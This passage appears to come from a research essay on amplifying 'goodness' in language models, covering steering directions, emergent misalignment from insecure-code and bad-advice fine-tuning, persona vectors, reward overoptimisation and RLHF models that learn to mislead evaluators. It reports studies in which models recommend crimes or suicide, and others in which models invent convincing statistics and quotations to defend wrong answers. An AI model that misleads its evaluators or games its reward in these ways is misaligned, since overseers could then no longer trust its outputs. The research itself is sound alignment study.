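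They preferred to raise the threshold for the positive label. For most tasks, about 40 per cent of the robot's attempts qualified. For folding T-shirts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they raised the threshold until only about 10 per cent of the data qualified. The label then marked the faster folding already in the data, so they could use it to request faster folding without asking the robot to go beyond its examples.

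## Whether a model holds goodness as one internal direction

Guidance and weight extrapolation both exaggerate a difference without anyone needing to know how the model represents it. Steiner's more specific hope depended on the model representing goodness as a single quantity that a user could raise. Since 2025, researchers have found quantities inside language models that control a surprising range of behaviour. However, most of this work concerns bad behaviour, and it doesn't by itself show that anyone could push a model past the best behaviour it has learned.

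### Finding a direction and adding it

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, has 48 layers, and each list contains 5,120 numbers. A direction is another list of the same length. Researchers usually find one by collecting activations *h* from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then subtracting the averages:

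v = average of h with the property − average of h without it

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes:

h → h + αv

Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction. If v has length 1, this is

h → h − (h · v)v

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and that accurate summaries of the flatmate post averaged (3, 1) while inaccurate ones averaged (1, 1). The direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). Adding it once to the activations of a typical inaccurate summary gives (3, 1), the average for accurate ones. Adding it one and a half times gives (4, 1), which is past the accurate average. The model might treat (4, 1) as more accurate still, or it might never have learned to use such a value sensibly.

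Like a task vector, the direction picks up unwanted differences between the two groups, such as length. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reduced this problem by having the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the change in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker.

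### Insecure code and bad advice

The strongest reason to think that one internal quantity affects behaviour in many areas came from an accidental discovery. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

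A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count. According to Nadaf, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The code in the second control was nearly the same as the code that did produce the effect, which suggests that the model responded to what the code implied about its author. But this result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned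 after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of the areas, and stayed aligned after training on correct ones. When someone needed money quickly, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

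### Features, shared directions and persona vectors

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

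The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was most active on ordinary web text in which morally questionable characters speak. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

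One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them villains. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the villains more active, because villains are likely to give bad advice, and the model then shows their other habits too. The damage was easy to reverse. Training on little more than a hundred examples of secure code reduced the misaligned model's misalignment rate to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

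*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misaligned answers nearly back to the original levels. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

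Soligo and colleagues used average activations instead of a dictionary of features. They subtracted a misaligned model's average on its aligned answers from its average on its misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating the direction in several other misaligned models, including some trained on different data, made them behave better. The directions they extracted from different models were also very similar.

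Anthropic's persona vectors generalize the method. A researcher describes a trait in plain language, and an automated process generates responses with and without it. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, or track the model's activations along it to notice when the model's character is changing.

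Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any bad training by extracting it from the untouched Qwen model, and found that four unrelated subjects shared much of it. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this structure from its activations throughout. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random structure of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. The structure had four dimensions in each subject, so it was not a single direction.

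### Does the same direction work everywhere?

Soligo and colleagues measured how similar two directions were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most of their cosines were above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suspected that the cosines were so high because the datasets all had the same format, in which a user asks for advice and gets a bad answer. They compared a wider range of datasets, sometimes rewriting the same content in another format.

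| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Taking the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and ablating it from the one trained on medical advice made the second model more misaligned. So at least two directions lead to bad behaviour, and removing the wrong one can do harm.

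The third row of the table also gives reason to doubt that the direction represents goodness itself. The "unpopular tastes" are statements of harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet they produced nearly the same direction as dangerous medical advice. The two datasets share perversity more than immorality. Several of OpenAI's ten features fit this reading because they respond to sarcasm, and one responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

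Li and colleagues also measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts tended to draw less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, although it found moderate to high overlap between the changes in activations on training and test prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the existing results can't settle the dispute over causes, because each explanation rests on its own combination of models, data and training methods.

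### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started from the characters a model can play rather than from misbehaviour. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and pirate, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the helpful Assistant that developers train models to be. The paper defines the assistant axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles.

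The researchers tested the axis with prompts that tell a model to play a character who would agree to harmful requests. These prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, and steering towards the Assistant considerably reduced harmful answers. Steering away made the models more likely to claim a human life story and, at extreme settings, made two of them more likely to speak like mystics.

They also developed a gentler method called activation capping. Where *v* is the assistant axis and τ is a chosen level, it changes the activations to

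h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the model is at or above τ along the axis, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

This is probably the most useful application of an internal direction to good behaviour so far, but the axis measures how closely a model resembles the Assistant, which isn't quite the same as how good it is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, even though a model gives more harmful answers when it plays the demon. When the researchers steered base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, towards the Assistant end, the models described themselves as friendlier and more helpful, but one, Llama,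 also described itself as less creative and curious.

### From bad to good is not from good to better

In all of these experiments, the model had already learned the behaviour that steering produced. The villains, consultants and tutors all came from its training text. Turning a misaligned model back into an ordinary one shows that a direction connects two kinds of learned behaviour, but not that steering further in that direction would produce anything better than the good behaviour the model has learned.

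The measurements couldn't have revealed anything better. Wang and colleagues counted malicious or illegal answers, so a model that gives none scores zero whether its advice is adequate or excellent. Capping lifts activations to a level set near the Assistant's own average. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles on the main direction, the Assistant was already within 0.03 of one end. A large push beyond that end would leave the region where the researchers had found any characters.

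The opposite of a bad direction is also not necessarily a good one. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a bad persona while fine-tuning it on bad data. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 per cent, apparently because training compensated for the steering, though they ran each version only once. The textbook on RLHF describes a method for controlling personality that extracts separate vectors for the two ends of each trait, when one vector would be enough if the ends were exact opposites.

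Steering can make a model give misaligned answers more often than fine-tuning does. When Nadaf added his persona structure to the original model at increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the model fine-tuned on bad advice. At least 98 per cent of the answers in this range were coherent. This shows that the model misbehaved more often, not that its behaviour was worse than the worst it had read about. The matching result for goodness would be a model that reliably gives its best kind of answer, which is better than the average example but not better than the best one.

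### Training on narrow good examples

If training a model on bad advice about cars can make it behave worse in other areas, training it on good examples in one area might make it behave better in others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with supervised learning in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 good responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many categories for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

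Narrow training made the models safer well beyond the subject they were trained on. Even the weakest of the narrowly trained models gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. The models also improved on categories the researchers had carefully removed from the training data. But they were less safe than the broadly trained models, and the good responses they learned from were written by a much larger model. The experiment shows that narrow good data can bring a poor model closer to its teacher, but it provides no evidence that the model could overtake the teacher.

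Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran a similar test at OpenAI with reinforcement learning. They trained two models the same way, except that they replaced 5 per cent of one model's data with health conversations that rewarded honesty, caution and similar traits. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.40 and the other model scored 0.14.

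This is better evidence of broad improvement, but the method was not supervised learning, and a grader rewarded the model's own new answers. The tests also compare average behaviour. A model that cheats less than an otherwise identical model is more consistently honest, but it may not be more honest than the best behaviour in its training data.

Good behaviour may also be harder to make permanent than bad behaviour is to introduce. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training text gave them different starting levels of alignment. All four became misaligned after narrow bad fine-tuning, including those that started out best aligned. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical answers, the one that had been trained on good behaviour across many areas lost less of its good behaviour than the comparison model.

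### What happens at large steering strengths

A user who wants more goodness than any example contains would have to steer hard, and hard steering damages the writing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on many kinds of persona. The intended trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength increased and were close to zero at the highest strengths.

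Coherence can fall steeply as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misalignment on 313 prompts. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one was misaligned. Only 63 were coherent at strength 3 and four at strength 5, so the range between too little steering and too much was narrow in that setup.

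In Nadaf's experiment, the trait kept growing after the writing broke down. One step past the dose that gave 45.4 per cent, most answers were incoherent, but 87 per cent of the coherent ones were misaligned. So the direction may still have represented the trait while the push disrupted everything else the activations encode. Steiner asks for "slightly" more than any example, which might avoid this disruption because small doses did little damage.

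There is less evidence for good traits. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered towards honesty and compassion, and found that when the same push was applied everywhere, coherence fell as the push got stronger. More selective methods changed the activations in a more controlled way. The paper compared the results with a malicious baseline and an aligned one, so it too measured a recovery.

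### One kind of goodness or several

A single goodness direction would be most plausible if a model that improved in one respect usually improved in the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this pattern in a large set of alignment tests given to a range of OpenAI models. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is very weak but higher than chance would produce. The best single factor explained 28 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 15 to 21 per cent when the scores were shuffled. Some shared tendency seems to exist, but it doesn't explain most of the variation.

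Lu and colleagues also needed several directions to map characters, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, to account for 70 per cent of the differences between roles. OpenAI's features also had distinct effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without reducing its factual accuracy, while one of the sarcasm features did reduce it.

There is especially clear evidence that a model can be helpful without being harmless. Del Pinal and colleagues' starting model had learned to be helpful and was almost completely unsafe. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained against a reward model to answer every request. Even before they fine-tuned it, this training for compliance had caused harm that users hadn't asked for: 7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to people who had asked how to deal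 with an ordinary problem. A model asked for a higher overall score may therefore improve on one quality by getting worse on the other, unless the prompt gives each quality its own score.

Style is mixed in as well, as it was in OpenAI's summarisation reward model, which had a length bias. Even with identical responses, about 18 per cent of Nadaf's shared persona structure overlapped with the structure for writing style. In the steering experiments on compassion, the aligned responses ran to several hundred tokens and the malicious ones were far shorter, so subtracting the two averages would give a direction that represented longer responses as well as compassion.

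### When people disagree and nobody is mistaken

Another reason Steiner doubted that goodness is one thing is that two people can disagree about what is good without either being mistaken or defective. They may disagree, for example, about how much of one's income to give to charity, or whether to infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. In the 2021 discussion, Wentworth objected to human feedback because people misjudge results, and Steiner replied that it has problems even when they don't.

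Wentworth answered that such questions are a small part of what people value. Most human values are so obvious that nobody calls them moral questions. People who ask for a fusion power plant design also want one that nobody can easily turn into a bomb, but they may not think to say so. An AI that was stuck on the ethics of charity would already have learned not to kill everyone as a side effect of another task. He said aligning an AI to one person chosen at random would probably turn out reasonably well. Steiner objected that fine-tuning a model to discuss morality wouldn't achieve this, and Wentworth agreed but didn't see how it affected his point.

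A small calculation shows what separates them. Suppose labellers score advice on its quality *q*, which they all value, and on its position *c* on some contested question. Sixty per cent give a score of q + kc and forty per cent give q − kc, where *k* is how much the contested question matters to them. The average score is

0.6(q + kc) + 0.4(q − kc) = q + 0.2kc

The direction that raises this average fastest moves *c* by 0.2k for every unit of *q*. For each such step, the minority's own score changes by

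1 − k(0.2k) = 1 − 0.2k²

The minority gains 0.8 if *k* is 1 and loses 0.8 if *k* is 3. In the second case, asking for still more "goodness" makes the advice steadily worse by the minority's standards. Wentworth in effect expects *k* to be small for the values that matter most, while Steiner was thinking of questions where it is large.

Del Pinal and colleagues' results partly support each of them. They wrote their good responses according to four sets of principles. Under one, actions are judged by their consequences, under another by fixed duties, and under a third by the virtues of the person acting. The fourth required the model to serve humans and defer to them. Training on each set reduced unsafe responses, which suggests a large shared component. But on 360 questions about ethical beliefs, training on consequences made a model agree more with consequentialist statements and less with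 statements about duty, while training on duty did the reverse. Training therefore hadn't simply strengthened a general tendency to "be good". The fourth set of principles gave less clear results.

Even a single labeller can have preferences about his own preferences, which complicates grading. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes will grade advice about smoking differently depending on whether he reports what he likes or what he wishes he liked. Steiner thought this problem had few parallels in medicine and immediately led beyond what people can evaluate directly. Wentworth also thought it was hard to tell whether a given decision is what even one person wants.

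In his later post, Steiner noted that when people imagine better versions of themselves, they have some idea of how strong each ethical quality should be, rather than just wanting more of every one. Someone who wishes to be more generous doesn't usually want to give away everything he owns. A direction has no such stopping point built in. Lu and colleagues could choose a stopping point for activation capping because they had thousands of ordinary Assistant responses to measure, but nobody has a sample of responses from the more generous person the user would like to become.

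## High scores that do not mean high quality

A user who asks for a summary graded 8 wants one that deserves an 8. But readers and reward models overrate some summaries, so asking for a high grade selects for their mistakes as well as for quality. How much of a high grade reflects quality depends on how large the mistakes can get and whether something in the text causes them.

### How much of a high score is error

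Let V be the true quality of a summary, E the error in its grade and S = V + E the grade itself, all measured from the average for that post. Suppose V and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σV² and σE². To find the average quality of summaries with grade *s*, choose a number *c* that makes V − cS uncorrelated with S:

Cov(V − cS, S) = σV² − c(σV² + σE²) = 0

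This gives c = σV²/(σV² + σE²). For quantities that are jointly normal, being uncorrelated means being independent, so learning the grade leaves the average of V − cS at zero. Therefore

average of V given S = s: s · σV² / (σV² + σE²)

If quality and error have equal variances, on average half of a high score's distance above the mean is error. Requesting a score 3 points above the mean therefore yields an expected quality 1.5 points above it. In the flatmate example, where the average grade is 5, a summary graded 8 would deserve about 6.5.

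In this case, each extra point requested adds half a point of quality, however high the request, so the user gets a smaller improvement than requested, but asking for more never makes the output worse.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

The two training methods differ when the errors are random. Suppose a reader gives a summary too high a grade because she is in a good mood. Nothing in the text predicts her mood, so a reward model trained on enough grades learns only the average grade, V, for each kind of summary. RLHF then raises V. A score-conditioned model trained on single readers' grades learns which summaries accompany a grade of 3, including those that got it by luck, so it delivers the 1.5. Russo's warning about cut-offs that favour lucky outputs concerns the same weakness.

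One remedy is to have four readers with independent errors grade each summary. Averaging their grades cuts the error variance to a quarter, so a request for a score of 3 yields a quality of 2.4. A developer can also train on a reward model's scores instead of individual grades.

Neither averaging scores nor training a reward model removes a mistake that readers share. If hurried readers overrate summaries that sound confident, averaging preserves the error and the reward model learns it. RLHF and score conditioning then gain the same amount of quality for a given increase in score, at least when quality (V) and error (E) are normally distributed. RLHF multiplies each summary's probability by exp(S/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(E/β). This raises the average of V by σV²/β and the average of E by σE²/β. With equal variances, an RLHF model whose summaries score 3 on average has an average quality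 of 1.5, the same as a score-conditioned model asked for a 3.

### Errors with heavy tails

When V and E are normally distributed, high scores contain some quality and some error, because large deviations in either are extremely rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 above it. If V and E both have variance 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to consist of 3 points of quality and 3 of error as of no quality and 6 of error.

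Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, warned that this reassuring conclusion depends on the bell curve's thin tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a moderate error combined with moderately high quality.

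The table shows the effect for two error distributions, both with variance 1. The error is normal in the middle column. In the last column, its density is proportional to 1/(1 + e²)², which has a heavy tail. Quality is normal with variance 1 in both cases.

| Requested score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
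| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

At a score of 3, the average quality of the summaries is almost the same under both kinds of error. At higher scores, heavy-tailed errors account for more of the score, and the quality of the summaries falls back towards the average. Heavy-tailed errors also make extreme scores much more common. About one summary in 4,500 would score above 10, compared with fewer than one in a trillion under normal errors. A large dataset would therefore contain some of these summaries, so a request for a 10 would be within the training range but would barely improve quality.

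Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that reach it falls back to the average for all outputs, provided that:

- quality and error are independent;
- quality has a finite average;
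- the error is subexponential, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it;
- extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error (the ratio of their tail probabilities must shrink faster than 1/t as the threshold *t* grows).

But they also proved that if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the required score rises.

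Thomas and Kwa acknowledged that treating optimisation as conditioning on a high score is a strong assumption, because real training has many other biases. The assumption is more natural for Steiner's method, since a perfectly trained score-conditioned model does condition on the score.

### Are the errors like that in practice?

A grade between 1 and 10 can't be wrong by more than 9 points, so errors in human grades on a fixed scale have no heavy tail. A reward model's scores have no such limit. To check for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reward model score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of outputs would produce a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less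 than 0.03. These results suggest that the model's errors are light-tailed, although the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. One reviewer of the original post gave the example of an expert judging a proposal for making AI safe, whose opinion is normally a good guide to the proposal's merit, but not if it contains extremely clever manipulation. The error then depends on the kind of proposal, unlike random noise. Thomas and Kwa agreed that the assumption fails in real life. They expected complicated plans to be both more consequential and harder to judge, though some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. They explained under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that they had assumed independence because they found it more interesting that optimisation can fail even when errors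 are independent.

Without independence, even normal errors can do harm. If quality and error have covariance *k*, the average quality at score *s* becomes

s · (σV² + k) / (σV² + σE² + 2k)

Suppose readers overrate poor summaries because a summary that leaves out the difficult details reads more smoothly. With σV² = 1, σE² = 4 and k = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so requesting a score of 3 yields a quality of −0.75, which is worse than the average summary. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and attributes the difference to the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that light-tailed errors can also produce the strong form.

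### The curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-N

OpenAI's summarisation experiment had shown quality rising and then falling as optimisation increased. Measuring the curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

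With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Quality rises at first, while the α term dominates, and peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-N would peak at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt, and would lose its whole gain by *d* = 5.

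Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope approaches infinity.

Using larger proxies or training them on more data reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and overoptimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty only made training stop earlier and did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

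These curves show both problems discussed above. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula for normal errors and pointed out that under it, the gold score could never fall while the proxy score rose. It did fall, so something else must have been happening. They mainly attributed the fall to responses unlike any the proxy had trained on, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) reports an extreme case. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, a model kept repeating phrases about ensuring "transparency and integrity". The response scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model.

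### What later work has changed

Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, though a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. Correcting the training objective for length did not eliminate overoptimisation. This matters for score-conditioned models because they, too, store what they learn about quality in the same model that generates the text.

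In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes four possible quality curves that Khalaf and colleagues identified for methods such as best-of-N: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Wahi also notes that the usual KL formula for best-of-N, which Gao and colleagues used for their horizontal axis, gives only an upper limit.

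The largest revision concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simple model, the gain in quality cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't help without more comparisons, and the logarithm grows slowly. With *p* at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by less than 40 per cent.

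They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M for both best-of-N and an idealised version of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy, however, log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

The limit applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including score-conditioning. But the proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so the comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared. Steiner hoped instead for a shared dimension that would let a model learn about 8s from the difference between 3s and 7s. The theorem isn't evidence against this idea, because it rules it out by assumption. The experiments are more relevant, because real networks do generalise between responses and the slow growth still appeared.

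### Is a score-conditioned model safer near its data?

Exact conditioning on a score s can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most 1/p(s | x). If the requested score is fairly common, one-in-a-million nonsense therefore stays rare, however highly the scorer rates it. This protects against the bizarre outputs at the far end of the overoptimisation curves, while RLHF with a weak KL penalty lacks this protection.

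Wahi emphasises that staying close to the data does not protect against scoring mistakes on common outputs. Suppose a fifth of people write confident summaries that get a key fact wrong, another fifth write accurate ones, and only these two kinds earn a 7. If hurried readers give a 7 to 40 per cent of the confident summaries and 20 per cent of the accurate ones, two thirds of the summaries a model produces when asked for a 7 will be wrong. The KL divergence from the data is only about 1, compared with 14 for OpenAI's larger summariser.

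A small KL divergence is even less reassuring if errors have heavy tails. With the heavy-tailed error in the table above, a model could raise its average score by more than a point if just one in a thousand of its answers scored at least 1,000. The divergence would be about 0.014, and the other 999 answers would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

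The limit of 1/p(s | x) doesn't apply above the training range, where the network extrapolates from whatever it learned, including mistakes. Gao and colleagues proposed measuring the result in future work by requesting a range of proxy scores from a Decision Transformer and recording the gold score obtained at each. A similar test for text could use grades from a flawed proxy, remove all training examples above a certain grade, request higher grades, and score the responses with the gold model. That would separate the harm caused by wrong grades from the harm caused by unfamiliar requests.

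The nearest measurements come from diffusion models. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) tested a score-conditioned model on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose theoretical maximum reward is 400. The reward obtained fell once the requested reward passed 320, even though targets just above that were still theoretically achievable. The recorded rewards were accurate, so wrong labels can't explain the fall. In an experiment with images, Yuan and colleagues raised the requested score from 2 to 10. The images became more colourful and vivid, as the higher score required, but their quality got worse. This is a direct example of a request producing more of what the score measures and less of what a user would want, though the evidence is only a set of sample pictures, with no measured curve.

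### Wentworth's objection and Cotra's reply

In all these experiments, researchers could see the true quality fall because they had a gold model or a simulator, or could judge the outputs by eye. In 2021, Wentworth objected that relying on human feedback produces outputs that only look good. He was concerned with cases where nobody can see the true quality, because people can't reliably evaluate results in difficult areas and sometimes don't know enough to ask the right question. He thought this was the most likely way for Cotra's programme to fail, and he expected any project that relied entirely on human feedback to be useless at best.

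He also expected such projects to give the most impressive demonstrations. If training selects outputs that look good to people, those outputs will also look good to investors and engineers, so the usual signs of success will appear whether or not the method works.

Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. She replied that her proposal went beyond human feedback, since sandwiching asks non-experts to match what experts could do. She endorsed Wentworth's condition that training use no data from the experts. She also doubted that relying on feedback alone would produce the most impressive results, because she thought machine-learning researchers would be more impressed by a method that turned weak judgements into expert-level work.

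Wentworth answered that it is much easier to make something that looks impressive than to solve the hard problem. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a general way without major conceptual progress. He compared sandwiching to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. People have faced this problem for centuries, he argued, and an owner who is also a legal expert still gets a better contract. Cotra thought researchers had put too little effort into the AI version to know whether it was easy or hard.

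### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the objection on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers first trained 7-billion-parameter models to imitate human-written solutions, then used PPO to train them on rewards meant to resemble ordinary human judgement.

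For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train one. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which model they were judging.

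| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent about as much time on the RLHF model's output as on the original model's, and most of them individually became less accurate, so neither laziness nor a few gullible people can explain the result.

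The original model's arguments often switched from one answer to the other, which revealed its mistakes. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the same algorithm but rewarded true correctness. Accuracy improved and the models' outputs misled people far less, so the flawed reward was responsible for the problem.

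The evaluators had only a few minutes, and more time or better tools might have helped them. The models were small by current standards, and the programming reward was a deliberately weak stand-in for human judgement. The results show that training on ordinary judgements can produce the failure Wentworth described, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

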